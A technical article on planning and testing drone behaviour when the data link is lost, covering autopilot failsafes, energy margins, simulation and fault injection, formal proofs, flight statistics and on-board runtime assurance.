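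Returning home is the usual choice, and it suits a drone that has just flown a clear route and has plenty of energy. But the return path may differ from the outbound one. *A Review of the Operational Use of UAS in Public Safety Emergency* (Ray, Singer and Ahmed, 2022) describes a Colorado rescue team whose drones have return-to-home as their only contingency mode. A critical item on the team's pre-flight checklist is setting the return height so that the drone clears any ridge on the way home. ArduPilot can also retrace the outbound path, which avoids unknown obstacles but may use more energy than a straight line.

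Waiting works when the break is likely to be short. By default, PX4 holds position for a set time before it takes a more serious action. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* describes a two-stage default response for fixed-wing aircraft, which first circle, partly because they may pick up the signal again while turning, and then return. Behind the valley wall, waiting cannot restore contact, and each minute of it reduces the illustrative drone's remaining range by 900 m. A fixed-wing drone also needs enough room to circle between the slopes.

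If the operator expected to lose the link, continuing the flight is normally right. It can also be right after an unexpected loss late in a flight, when the landing place ahead is closer than home. But whatever broke the link may also have damaged other systems. A power fault that has cut off the radio may soon stop the navigation computer, and continuing takes the drone further from the people who could recover it.

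A drone that loses its link might also disrupt other air traffic, whether it continues or suddenly turns round. In *UAS Contingency Management*, Fern, Rorie and Shively describe a simulation in which 12 retired air traffic controllers handled a busy sector near Los Angeles with one large drone in it. In different runs, the drone lost its link and turned back after one minute, turned back after eight minutes, or kept to its planned course. The researchers expected sudden turns to cause the most trouble, but found no significant differences in how often aircraft came too close, in efficiency or in workload. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The controllers could also see the traffic and talk to the drone's operator. Neither is likely to be true for a small drone low in a valley, so the result supports continuing only where somebody is separating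 the traffic.

Landing on the spot is the natural choice for a drone that can no longer navigate. ArduPilot's multirotor version lands instead of returning if its satellite position is unusable. The weakness is that the drone comes down on whatever is below, which on the illustrative route might be the road, the pipeline or a river.

A diversion avoids this by sending the drone to a site that the operator has surveyed. PX4 stores such sites as rally points. A site can change after the survey, for example if a farmer parks a trailer on it or lets cattle in, so somebody has to recheck it from time to time. PX4 also does not check whether a rally point lies inside the inner geofence. A drone diverting to a site near the edge of the corridor could reach that fence, stop, and hover there until its battery runs low, because the operator cannot take over without a link.

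No single procedure suits the whole illustrative route. Before km 3, the drone should wait briefly and then return. Between km 3 and km 9 it should continue if it has enough energy, and after km 9 it should usually carry on to the landing site at km 12. Crews of large military drones make such changes during the flight. A US Department of Defense accident report on an MQ-9 describes a pilot who, following the checklist, updated the starting point of the aircraft's emergency mission and tried to send it before landing. Operators can't send updates during the stretch without a data link, so the flight plan must already contain the changes at take-off.

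This is difficult with standard settings. PX4 can ignore the loss of a data link in chosen flight modes, but a mode usually covers the whole mission. An exception for automatic missions would stop the drone from turning round at km 3, but would also make it ignore a real radio failure at km 1. Lengthening the timeout doesn't help either, because the silence lasts 400 seconds in still air and 600 seconds if a headwind slows the drone to 10 m/s. A timeout long enough for both would delay the response to any real failure by more than ten minutes. The operator therefore needs additional software that changes the setting according to the drone's position, and this software also has to be tested.

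### When two faults occur together

Faults often occur together because they have a common cause. A jammer may block satellite navigation as well as the data link, leaving a drone that is set to return on losing contact with no reliable way to find home. In an automatic mission without a valid position, PX4 tries to return, then to land, and finally just to descend. The drone may therefore land in the middle of a valley even though the operator chose "return".

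PX4 ranks its failsafe actions (automatic responses to faults) by severity, from a warning through holding, returning and landing to stopping the motors and ending the flight. If two faults trigger different actions, PX4 takes the more severe one. For example, if one fault triggers a return and another triggers a landing, the drone lands.

A more severe action isn't always safer. Suppose the example drone is returning because of a radio fault, and its battery falls to the immediate-landing level while it is above the 600 m of road on the earlier route. It will try to land on the road. The operator can avoid this by setting the landing level high enough to leave at least the 40 seconds needed to clear the road, and by having the drone fly to a diversion site before its battery gets that low.

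ArduPilot warns of a worse combination in fixed-wing drones that can also land vertically. Some receivers can send preset control values when they lose the pilot's signal. If the operator configures the autopilot to accept these values as normal commands, it cannot detect the loss of signal. A drone with a low battery may already be landing to avoid a crash when it drops out of radio range. The preset values then switch it to another mode, which cancels the landing and causes the crash, even though the low battery was the more urgent fault. ArduPilot's multirotor version has an option that makes a drone continue a landing it has started even if another failsafe triggers.

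An operator can work through combinations of faults on paper. Six kinds of fault (link, position, battery, wind, geofence and motor) make 15 pairs. For each pair, the operator writes down which action should take priority, then compares it with what the autopilot does. PX4 has an online simulation of its failsafe logic that can be used for this comparison. On the illustrative flight, a battery fault should nearly always take priority over a link fault, because a drone can land safely without contact but can't stay up without power. There are another 20 combinations of three faults, and few operators will examine them all.

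### How far the drone can go before it must decide

Suppose the illustrative drone has 1,000 seconds of usable endurance, after the operator has set aside a reserve for landing and for an ageing battery. It flies at 15 m/s through the air whatever the wind, so its power use stays roughly constant and only its speed over the ground changes. To fly a distance x and come back takes x/v_out + x/v_back seconds. If E is the endurance, the furthest point from which it can get home is:

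x = E × v_out × v_back ÷ (v_out + v_back)

| | Still air | 5 m/s headwind outbound | 5 m/s tailwind outbound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground speed out and back | 15 and 15 m/s | 10 and 20 m/s | 20 and 10 m/s |
| Last point for turning back | km 7.5 | km 6.7 | km 6.7 |
| Time for the full route | 800 s | 1,200 s | 600 s |
| Can it reach km 12? | Yes | No | Yes |

In still air, the drone can continue to the end from any point and arrive with 200 seconds to spare. Up to km 7.5, it can also turn back. A tailwind moves the last turning point closer to the start but makes the far end easier to reach.

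With a headwind, the drone passes the last point from which it can return home at km 6.7, after 667 seconds. Its usable energy lasts another 333 seconds, enough to fly 3.3 km further, so it runs out at km 10, before the end of the route. The operator regains contact at km 9, when the drone has 100 seconds of flight left.

If a headwind blows from the start, the operator can catch the problem at km 3. The drone arrives there after 300 seconds instead of 200, with 700 seconds of flight time left for 9 km that will take 900. A check at the edge of radio cover is therefore useful, because it is the last time a person can see the figures and call the drone back. But the wind may rise after the check. A drone that reaches km 3 in still air and then meets the same headwind has 800 seconds left for a stretch that needs 900, and runs out of flight time at km 11.

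Fixed rules fail in the same way. A rule that lets the drone turn back anywhere up to km 7.5 is correct in still air. In the headwind, the drone reaches km 7.5 with 250 seconds of energy left, enough to fly back only to km 2.5. A rule that turns it round with a quarter of its usable energy left has the same result, because the drone reaches that level at km 7.5 too. A time limit can be even worse. If the drone were ordered to return after 900 seconds, it would start back from km 9 with 100 seconds of energy.

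The rule therefore has to depend on measured energy and ground speed, and the drone has to keep recalculating while it has no data link. If it flies at 15 m/s through the air but 10 m/s over the ground, it has a 5 m/s headwind, and its ground speed on the way back should be about 20 m/s. From these speeds it can calculate the flight time to home, to the far end and to any site between them. It should act while it can still reach at least one of these places.

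The headwind case also needs a diversion site inside the silent stretch, and km 8 would do. The drone would arrive after 800 seconds with 200 seconds to spare. If it had already passed the site, it could turn back from as far as km 9.3. The drone could stop in an emergency at the clear places from the earlier survey, but a diversion site has to be somewhere it can sit for hours without endangering anyone and where a crew can collect it.

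PX4 has a failsafe that does part of this calculation. It compares the remaining flight time with the time needed to return, including the climb, descent and landing, and starts a return when they are equal. On the illustrative flight, with home as the only destination and no safety margin, it would turn the drone round at km 7.5 on a normal day in still air, even though the drone would have 500 seconds of energy left and the far end would be only 300 seconds away. To avoid this, the operator could enter km 12 as a rally point and use the PX4 return setting that also considers the nearest eligible rally point.

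The failsafe can also be inactive without any warning. If nobody has entered the battery's capacity, for instance, PX4 may have no estimate of the remaining flight time, and the return then never triggers. Some return settings also disable it whenever a mission is loaded. Only the ordinary battery-level failsafe is then left, which has the weakness of a fixed rule. An operator should therefore make the flight-time failsafe trigger in a test flight in wind, to check that it works and learn how accurate the estimated return time is.

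### When the link returns midway

A link that returns partway through a lost-link procedure can also cause trouble. ArduPilot's fixed-wing version goes back to its previous mode if contact returns during the first, short stage. Once the second stage has begun, it stays in the new mode until somebody changes it. The multirotor version also stays in its failsafe mode after reconnecting. This behaviour is predictable, but an operator who sees the screen updating again may wrongly assume that the mission has resumed.

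On the illustrative flight, the signal is likely to be intermittent around km 9. If the flight plan restores the ordinary return rule at that point, a signal loss of a few seconds could send the drone back into the valley, where there is no signal. It would be safer to restore the rule only after the link has been steady for, say, 20 seconds.

The US Navy may have had a timing problem of this kind with the MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter weighing over a tonne. On 2 August 2010, operators at Patuxent River in Maryland lost contact about 75 minutes into a test flight, according to FlightGlobal (2010). The lost-link procedure should have brought the helicopter straight back to the airfield to land, according to a Navy commander quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. Instead, it flew 23 miles north-west and entered the restricted airspace around the capital.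 CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* cites a Navy spokesman as saying it was about 40 miles from Washington.

The operators regained control after about 20 minutes by switching to another ground control station, and landed the helicopter at Webster Field. By then the North American air defence command was about to send F-16 fighters, according to Agence France-Presse's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010). Admiral Winnefeld, who led the command, said officers had reviewed their options but were "not close" to shooting the helicopter down.

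The Navy blamed a software anomaly that allowed the aircraft not to follow its programmed procedures. It restricted operations and developed a correction. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) gives a more specific explanation second-hand, based on reporting by Aviation Week. A command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link procedure and made it abandon that procedure. If so, the plan contained the right response, but the software dropped it during the changeover.

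The fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours and the Navy knew of no similar incident, but that is weak reassurance about a fault that occurs only when a command arrives at one particular moment. The illustrative drone crosses the edge of radio cover twice on every flight, or 80 times a month, and a command could arrive during the changeover at any crossing. The flight plan should specify whether the command or the change of mode takes effect. One reasonable choice is to let the drone accept a new command only after it has finished changing mode and reported its state.

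Unlike an operator in a valley, the Navy also had a second station that could reach the helicopter and a transponder that was still alerting air traffic controllers to the lost communications. No second station outside the valley could reach the illustrative drone at km 5, so a separate on-board check, such as the geofence, would have to stop it.

### What no plan can list in advance

Ray and colleagues reviewed 114 emergency callouts in which the Colorado team flew drones between 2016 and 2021. The team often used automatic flight modes to photograph accident and crime scenes, where there is little movement and one or two flights are usually enough. It rarely used preset patterns in searches, because they took a long time to set up and covered a ditch where somebody might shelter in the same way as the open field beside it. It never used them in wildland fires.

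One callout in August 2020 shows why. The team sent a drone to watch a small fire started by lightning. During the flight, firefighters reported another strike, so the crew redirected the drone, which found smoke and a burning patch about 3 m square. The crew then used the drone to find a nearby house and the best way in, and as a beacon for the arriving firefighters. Nobody had reported this second fire when the drone took off.

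A rule can also be wrong for a case its author never considered. That November, the team was searching for a missing hiker near a mountain peak when a software limit stopped the drone about 500 m above its launch point, with the peak another 130 m up. The height limit makes sense over flat ground, but here it kept the drone below the area the crew wanted to search. The crew at least knew this at the time and could look for another launch site.

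Even on a quiet pipeline route, something can happen that the flight plan has no rule for. Suppose an injured walker at km 6 of the illustrative route waves at the drone. A pilot watching the video would stop and call for help. The drone would photograph the walker and fly on, and nobody would know until someone looked at the pictures after landing. If somebody thought of this case beforehand, the operator could add a rule for people who wave. The operator could instead add a general rule that sends the drone to the nearest diversion site when anything unusual happens. That rule would still need a measurement that separates the unusual from the ordinary, and the drone's battery, position and wind estimates would be the same whether or not there was an injured walker in the valley.

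## Testing the plan and the software before release

Testing can show whether the rules in the flight plan do what the operator intended, and whether the drone's software follows them. It can't supply a rule for the injured walker if nobody thought of one. It makes sense to run the quickest and least risky tests first. A computer can check a plan in seconds and a set of simulations may take a weekend, but a test flight can destroy the drone.

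### Checking the plan by computer

Before simulating anything, software can compare the plan with terrain data, airspace restrictions and the drone's energy.

A terrain check has to cover the ground between waypoints as well as the ground below them. If two waypoints are each 50 m above the ground, and a knoll between them rises 45 m above the straight line joining the ground below them, the drone would clear the knoll by 5 m. Sampling the illustrative route every 10 m gives about 1,200 points. The drone might divert from any of them, so four diversion sites add about 4,800 emergency paths to check, far too many for a person to inspect. Terrain data often leaves out cables and new masts, so someone still has to inspect the valley in person.

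The airspace check covers the same paths at the planned time of flight. The operator has to repeat it on the day of the flight because an authority may have closed the airspace since the last check.

An energy check can show that a plan's rules conflict. With 1,000 seconds of usable endurance, the illustrative drone can complete its 12 km only if it averages at least 12 m/s over the ground, which limits the headwind to 3 m/s. The rule that it must cross the silent stretch within 500 seconds implies the same minimum speed. But the plan allows winds of up to 8 m/s, and in a headwind that strong the trip would take more than 1,700 seconds. A drone that took off into a 6 m/s headwind would comply with the wind limit but almost certainly end up at a diversion site. The operator should either keep the drone on the ground when the headwind exceeds 3 m/s or accept frequent diversions.

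### Simulating wind, sensor error and obstacles

In software-in-the-loop simulation, the real autopilot code runs on an ordinary computer and flies a virtual drone. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) describes how the PX4 autopilot sends commands to such a drone and receives simulated sensor data. Gallo's simulator randomly varies the mission, weather, sensor errors and starting conditions between runs. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, lets the operator estimate how often a plan fails, provided that the random values resemble real ones.

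Random runs may miss a rare but dangerous combination, so researchers also write programs that search for dangerous cases. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) describes an annual competition in which such programs place box-shaped obstacles in an area of 70 by 40 m, trying to make a drone that uses PX4's obstacle-avoidance software fly too close to them. The organisers score how close the drone came and how much the test cases differ from one another. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) describes one of the entries and counts a flight as dangerous if the drone comes within 1.5 m of an obstacle. A full simulation can take several minutes, so this entry first tests obstacle layouts in a less accurate simulator that is about ten times faster.

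A search for the worst cases finds weaknesses efficiently, but its results don't measure how often the drone would fail in normal use, because those cases weren't chosen at random. An operator needs random runs to estimate the failure rate and a search to find failures that the random runs miss.

Both methods vary only what the simulator models. Real flights can supply some of the missing detail. *Simulation-based Testing of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles with Aerialist* presents a test bench and reports that generating simulated tests from real flight logs made them more realistic.

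### Injecting faults

The operator also has to cause faults on purpose. In *A Comprehensive Study on Drones Resilience*, Khan, Ivaki and Madeira examined how the PX4 autopilot behaves when the sensors that measure acceleration and rotation give false readings. They simulated ten missions over Valencia and introduced the false readings 90 seconds after take-off, for 2, 5, 10 or 30 seconds. They applied each of seven kinds of false reading to the accelerometer, the gyroscope or both, which made 840 faulty flights.

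Faults lasting 2 seconds made 80% of the missions fail, and 73% of those failures were crashes. Faults lasting 30 seconds made about 90% fail, but 34% of those failures were crashes, apparently because the failsafe more often had time to act. The failsafe took at least 1.9 seconds to act, and the example drone would fly 28 m in that time.

The study probably overstates the danger of an ordinary sensor fault, because the researchers assumed that all the backup sensors failed in the same way. The differences between kinds of fault are more useful to an operator. The drones completed 67.5% of missions when the accelerometer reported zero, but 2.5% when it reported its maximum value. Someone who tested accelerometer failure only by setting the reading to zero would greatly overestimate how well the drone copes with it.

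PX4 has its own tool for injecting faults. In version 1.14, the tool was off by default, worked only in simulation and did not support many types of failure, according to PX4's Korean manual page, *시스템 장애 주입*.

Link loss needs separate tests because the right response depends on where the drone is. On the illustrative route, the operator could break the link every 100 m along the 6 km that have radio coverage, which gives 60 places. Testing each place with three durations (2 seconds, 10 seconds and the rest of the flight) and three wind conditions would take 540 runs, or 45 hours on one computer at five minutes per run. There is no link to break between km 3 and km 9, but the operator should include runs in which the radio has failed by the time the drone reaches km 9, and others in which contact returns briefly before that point.

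The drone takes nearly seven seconds to fly the 100 m between breaks, so these runs could easily miss a fault like the one reported in the Navy's Fire Scout, where a command apparently arrived just as the lost-link procedure was starting. Around km 3 and km 9, the operator should therefore shift the timing of link breaks and commands by perhaps a tenth of a second from one run to the next. Covering the ten seconds before and after each point takes another 200 runs per point for the breaks alone.

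Where the software keeps the mission also matters. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes a test in which the program commanding a drone was absent for four minutes of a 37.8-minute autonomous flight. A separate server held the mission, and the drone completed all 19 mission items. When language models supervised the same kind of mission themselves, only three of nine trials passed. The test involved a missing program rather than a broken radio link, but the same reasoning applies to a drone flying without a data link, which has to carry its whole mission on board.

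Every test run needs a written definition of success before it starts. *Quadrotor Three-Motor Emergency Landing*, a post on PX4's forum, describes 24 runs in which a drone had to land after losing a motor. A run counted as a safe landing only if the motors stopped and the drone descended no faster than 3 m/s, drifted no more than 5 m and tilted no more than 60 degrees. The post presents these limits as a way to label runs in one experiment. An operator with a small landing site beside a road would need a tighter limit on drift.

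### From the workshop to the valley

Next, the operator connects the real flight computer to the simulator. This hardware-in-the-loop test can reveal problems that don't appear on a desktop computer, such as a calculation that takes too long on the drone's smaller processor. In the workshop, the crew can also disconnect the antenna, cover the camera and run the battery down under load. These tests don't reproduce the cold and vibration of a real flight, or the way a hill blocks radio signals.

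The first real flights should have a link. The crew can start over an open field. They can then put a temporary relay on the ridge so that a pilot can watch the whole example route while the drone flies from km 3 to km 9 as if it had no contact. If the pilot has to intervene, the flight counts as a failure of the plan, even if the drone lands undamaged. After enough flights without intervention, the crew can switch the link off for 30 seconds over the field, then for one kilometre of the valley, and finally for all six kilometres.

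Just before release, the operator checks that the drone carries the same software and plan that the crew tested. Comparing hashes makes this easy. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. In the motor-failure experiment, the firmware hash in every log had to match the expected version. An operator should also check the settings, route, geofence, terrain data and any learned model this way, because two drones with identical firmware can behave differently if their settings differ. The hashes must be calculated from the files on the drone, not the copies on the laptop that sent them, since an upload can stop halfway or go to the wrong aircraft.

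### What a formal proof covers

A test shows what happened in one case, while formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a property holds in every case a model allows.

Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, combine proof and testing for a small drone that must fly along a wall in wind. They model two ways of estimating its position: satellite navigation, and a camera combined with motion sensors. A filter estimates the distances to the wall and the floor, in each case taking the median of the two current readings and the previous result, so a single bad reading has little effect. Controllers then steer the drone towards a target distance from each surface.

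The property has two parts. The drone must never come closer to the wall or floor than a minimum distance, and when it is far enough from either, it must move closer. Without the second part, a drone that flew off into the sky would satisfy the property.

The researchers proved statements about the filter and the controllers in Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof. They assumed that the sensors were accurate within their rated conditions, meaning good satellite reception and light wind, and that the drone's actual movement differed from its commands by no more than a set limit. Together, the proofs and assumptions imply that the property holds whenever all the rated conditions are met, as they were in 53% of the simulated scenes.

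Simulations covered the other 47%. After eight hours, the proofs and simulations together showed with 99.9% confidence that the drone satisfied the property in at least 99.81% of all scenes. Testing the whole system without any proofs gave 99.61% in the same time. The proofs therefore roughly halved the upper bound on the failure rate, from about 1 in 256 to about 1 in 526.

These figures are for the simulated drone, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. The assumptions would also be weakest in a valley, where the illustrative flight most depends on them, because the terrain can block satellite signals and funnel the wind. The filter helps when one sensor is briefly wrong, but not when both are wrong in the same direction.

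An assumption in a proof can fail simply because the drone flies too fast. *Verification of Behavior Trees with Contingency Monitors* (2024) describes a drone controller whose proof divided the world into a grid and assumed that the drone moved at most one square per step. At higher speeds the drone broke this assumption and violated the safety requirement, so the researchers had to add monitors before they could raise the speed safely. With 15 m squares and one-second steps, the illustrative drone would satisfy such an assumption in still air and break it in any tailwind.

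A proof about one layer of software also establishes little about the layers below. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a proved mission controller flying on a real drone, and notes that the proof does not cover whether fault detection works when a sensor is degraded but still running. According to *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026), engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center dealt with a similar gap by combining a proof about the code of their on-board monitors with randomised tests. They used the tests to show that the monitors would not crash or use too much time or memory.

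The main objection to formal verification has long been its cost. *Integrated Modeling, Verification, and Code Generation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2024) describes the cost as high and reports that verifying existing code is harder than writing and verifying code together. AI tools may be lowering that cost. Vin and colleagues used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to write the drone proofs in a few minutes. Writing a similarly complex set for a car by hand had taken them significant time. The proof checker Lean rejects invalid proofs whether a person or an AI wrote them, but it cannot check whether their assumptions hold where the drone flies.

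### Vision and other learned components

To prove that a component is correct, somebody first has to state exactly what it should do. This is easy for a filter that returns the middle of three numbers, but much harder for software that has to recognise a safe landing place in a photograph. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that engineers often choose machine learning because it can learn from examples when nobody can write a full specification. Writing rules about the numbers inside a neural network doesn't solve the problem, because those numbers have no clear meaning for the safety of the aircraft.

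Developers state the operating conditions for a component and test it across them. Any safety claim applies only within those conditions, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains.

Dario and colleagues set operating conditions for software that finds a runway in pictures taken during landing. These included clear daylight, a fully visible runway and a defined range of distances and angles. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 existing training pictures, about 64%, fell inside that range, and they discarded the rest. They also kept all pictures of the same runway in the same part of the data, because the pictures were so alike that a random split would have tested the model on scenes almost identical to those in its training data. For the final test they used 2,212 pictures of 79 other runways, and made 33,180 altered copies with fog, blur, noise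 or changed brightness.

The operator of the example drone could copy much of this. If the drone used a camera to choose landing places, the test pictures should come from places not in the training set and from every season in which it will fly. The drone must also be able to measure the conditions. Dario and colleagues could not check automatically for clear daylight because their runway pictures came with the aircraft's position and angle but no weather data.

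Software can also check for unfamiliar pictures. Dario and colleagues measured the brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges in each picture, and rejected any picture with an extreme value. If each measurement excludes the most extreme 1% of normal pictures, the four together could reject up to 4%. A drone that took one picture a second through the 400-second silence might reject as many as 16 normal pictures, with no operator to overrule it. Tests therefore have to count false alarms as well as missed problems.

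How familiar a picture is to the model does not reliably show whether the model will get it right. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) warns that a picture can look valid and lead to a confident answer even though the features the model normally relies on are missing, and proposes discarding such answers. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), the software instead flags answers that do not fit the known shape of the runway. That is a good check for runways, but a drone looking for a place to land in a meadow has no known shape to compare against.

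Regulators are still working out what evidence to require. On 10 November 2025, EASA published proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the AI Act (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's framework gives limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about the operation into evidence about a machine-learned component.

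### How many flights are enough?

Suppose each flight fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n flights without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%. For small p, the chance is close to e^(−np). Since e^(−3) is about 5%, the bound is about 3/n.

| Flights with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at 40 flights a month |
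|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 in 13 | 1 month |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 7.5 months |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 6 years and 3 months |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 62.5 years |

The true failure rate may be much lower than the bound, but the operator can't tell from the flights alone. A drone that fails once in 300 flights on average still has a 37% chance of completing 300 without a failure. One failure in n flights raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the operator would need about 470 flights to support a bound of 1 in 100. For the 99.9% confidence that Vin and colleagues use, the bound with no failures is 6.9/n.

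Real flights are also less independent than the formula assumes. Three hundred flights in calm autumn weather provide little evidence about flights in winter. If all of them used the same drone, they also provide little evidence about another drone with a badly fitted antenna.

A software change weakens the evidence further, because the earlier flights tested a different system. If the operator installed an update every three months and counted only flights with the current version, each version would make 120 flights and the upper bound on the failure rate would never fall below 2.5%. New terrain has a similar effect, as when the Ingenuity helicopter flew beyond the terrain it was designed for.

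A change such as a new label on the operator's screen should not require repeating every test, because it should not affect how the drone lands. Vin and colleagues recommend testing components separately so that only the changed ones need new tests. This works if the engineers know how the components affect one another. For example, a faster camera program could delay the navigation software if both run on the same processor.

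Simulation can provide enough test runs. At five minutes each, 30,000 runs would take one computer 104 days, or a hundred computers about a day. The resulting bound on the failure rate applies to the simulated drone, so the operator has to compare the simulator with real flights. If the simulation predicts that the drone will land with 200 seconds of energy left and the real drone lands with 120, the operator should not trust the simulated failure rate until somebody has explained the difference.

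Testing components separately can also reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose an accident happens only if the navigation fails and the geofence misses the error. If each passes 300 tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 1 in 100 with 95% confidence. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is below about 1 in 10,000. Reaching that bound takes 600 tests instead of 30,000, but confidence falls to about 90% because both individual bounds have to be right. The two failures are often linked, though, for example when the geofence relies on the same drifting position estimate as the navigation.

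The operator can also widen the permitted conditions in steps, starting with light wind, dry weather and a short time out of contact, and changing one condition at a time. This limits the harm from a serious mistake, because each new difficulty arises in otherwise familiar conditions. It does not reveal rare faults, since 30 successful flights at one step are still consistent with a failure rate of 1 in 10.

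### The final approval

Even after testing and statistical analysis, somebody has to decide on the day whether the drone should fly. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, the controller waits for approval before it uploads the flight path, arms the drone and takes off. Approval given before the upload cannot cover upload errors, so the hash comparison has to come after the upload, and a mismatch should prevent take-off.

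The person who approves the illustrative flight should see:

- what has changed since the last approved flight, in the software, the settings or the valley
- every failed test, including those that somebody later explained away
- today's forecast next to the conditions in which the drone has already flown
- when somebody last looked at each landing site
- the known situations for which the drone has no good response

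A long checklist can easily become a formality. With 30 items and 40 flights a month, the approver makes 1,200 monthly ticks, and almost every item is fine. After a while they may tick without looking, and anyone who relies on their signature will wrongly assume that they used their judgement. The risk is greater if they also prepared the plan, or if refusing a flight means an argument with the client.

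Software can check the items that need no judgement, such as the battery level and the hashes, and block the flight if one is wrong. The approver then has only a few questions to answer, the ones that need judgement. Asking for a value works better than asking for a tick, because an approver who has to write down the forecast headwind must look it up.

The operator can also test the approver by occasionally submitting a plan with a deliberate error while the drone is locked on the ground. The same statistics apply here, so an approver who catches ten errors out of ten might still miss up to one in four. Counting refusals is also useful. If someone has approved all 480 flights in a year without delaying any, the weather may have been suitable every time, but the operator should check the wind records to confirm it.

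## On-board checks that act when no operator can

Between km 3 and km 9 of the illustrative flight, only the drone's own equipment can correct a mistake that the tests and the approver both missed. The usual design for this is runtime assurance, in which a main controller flies the drone, a runtime monitor predicts whether the drone is about to break a limit, and a simple fallback takes over in time to prevent that.

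*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a crewed-aircraft case. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, saw the dive and shouted three times over the radio for him to recover. At about the third call an on-board system, Auto GCAS (Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System), rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Like a drone operator who has lost only the uplink, the instructor could see the danger but couldn't control the aircraft.

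### How the fallback takes over

The monitor repeats the same cycle throughout the flight:

1. The main controller proposes a command, such as continuing at 15 m/s.
2. The monitor predicts the drone's position and speed a moment later if it follows that command.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the drone within every limit from there.
4. If it could, the command goes through unchanged. If not, the fallback flies the drone.

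The third step makes the monitor act before the vehicle breaks a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. Their "safe set" is the set of states from which the fallback can keep the vehicle within its limits indefinitely. The monitor switches to the fallback when the next state would fall outside that set.

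Engineers can calculate the safe set before the flight, which leaves little work for the on-board computer but becomes impractical for complicated aircraft. The computer can instead simulate the fallback repeatedly during the flight. Auto GCAS does this by projecting its roll and pull-up over a digital terrain map, and it acts when the projected path, with a buffer, meets the ground. The simulation can account for changing surroundings, but its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

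A simple monitor can supervise a complicated controller because its task is easier. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that flying a planned route is far harder than predicting whether an aircraft will be safe over the next few moments. The fallback controller can also be simple. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 has a complex controller for normal flight and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747.

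The designer also has to decide when to return control to the main controller. If this happens as soon as the danger passes, the main controller may repeat the mistake, and the drone could move back and forth at the boundary until its battery runs low. Auto GCAS keeps control until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Some other designs keep control until a person resets them, which is impossible at km 5. The illustrative flight plan could allow one return to the route and send the drone to a diversion site if the fallback acts again.

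### What the guarantee depends on

The mathematical argument for runtime assurance is that the drone starts in the safe set, and each command either keeps it there or is replaced by a fallback that does. The drone therefore never leaves the safe set, whatever the main controller outputs.

This helps with the problem of software updates from the previous section. If the operator changes the main controller, the proof about the monitor and fallback still holds, provided that the drone itself handles as before. The new controller may still inspect pipelines badly or trigger the fallback on every flight, so the operator has to test for those faults.

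The guarantee holds only under several conditions:

- The fallback works from every state in the safe set, with the power and braking that the drone really has.
- The model predicts the drone's movement accurately, or the designer has allowed for a maximum error and the real error stays below it.
- The sensors give the monitor a correct enough picture of the drone's state.
- The monitor finishes its calculation in time and can override the main controller, even if the controller's software has crashed.
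- The fallback ends in a state where the drone can safely remain.

Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model no longer holds when the real aircraft deviates significantly from that model. Wind stronger than the designer allowed for would be enough to cause this. *Certified Control* adds that the monitor must be properly isolated from the rest of the system, and that the property it checks must be sufficient for safety. For example, even a perfect geofence monitor would not prevent a drone from hitting a cable inside the permitted corridor.

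The last condition rules out a fallback that only holds the drone at the geofence, because of the battery problem described earlier. In one example, Hobbs and colleagues include remaining fuel in a spacecraft's state. The illustrative drone's monitor should likewise track remaining battery charge, and the fallback should end with the drone on the ground at a surveyed site.

### ASTM F3269

The relevant standard is F3269, from the standards organisation ASTM. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), offered guidance on the evidence an applicant could give an aviation authority. The title of the current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), no longer limits the standard to unmanned aircraft.

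The standard lets a designer use a main controller that was not developed to traditional aerospace standards, including an off-the-shelf product. But ASTM requires the components that provide the protection to meet the level of design assurance (rigour in development and checking) set by a safety assessment. The standard also addresses how to determine safe boundaries and how much of the aircraft's behaviour the protection covers.

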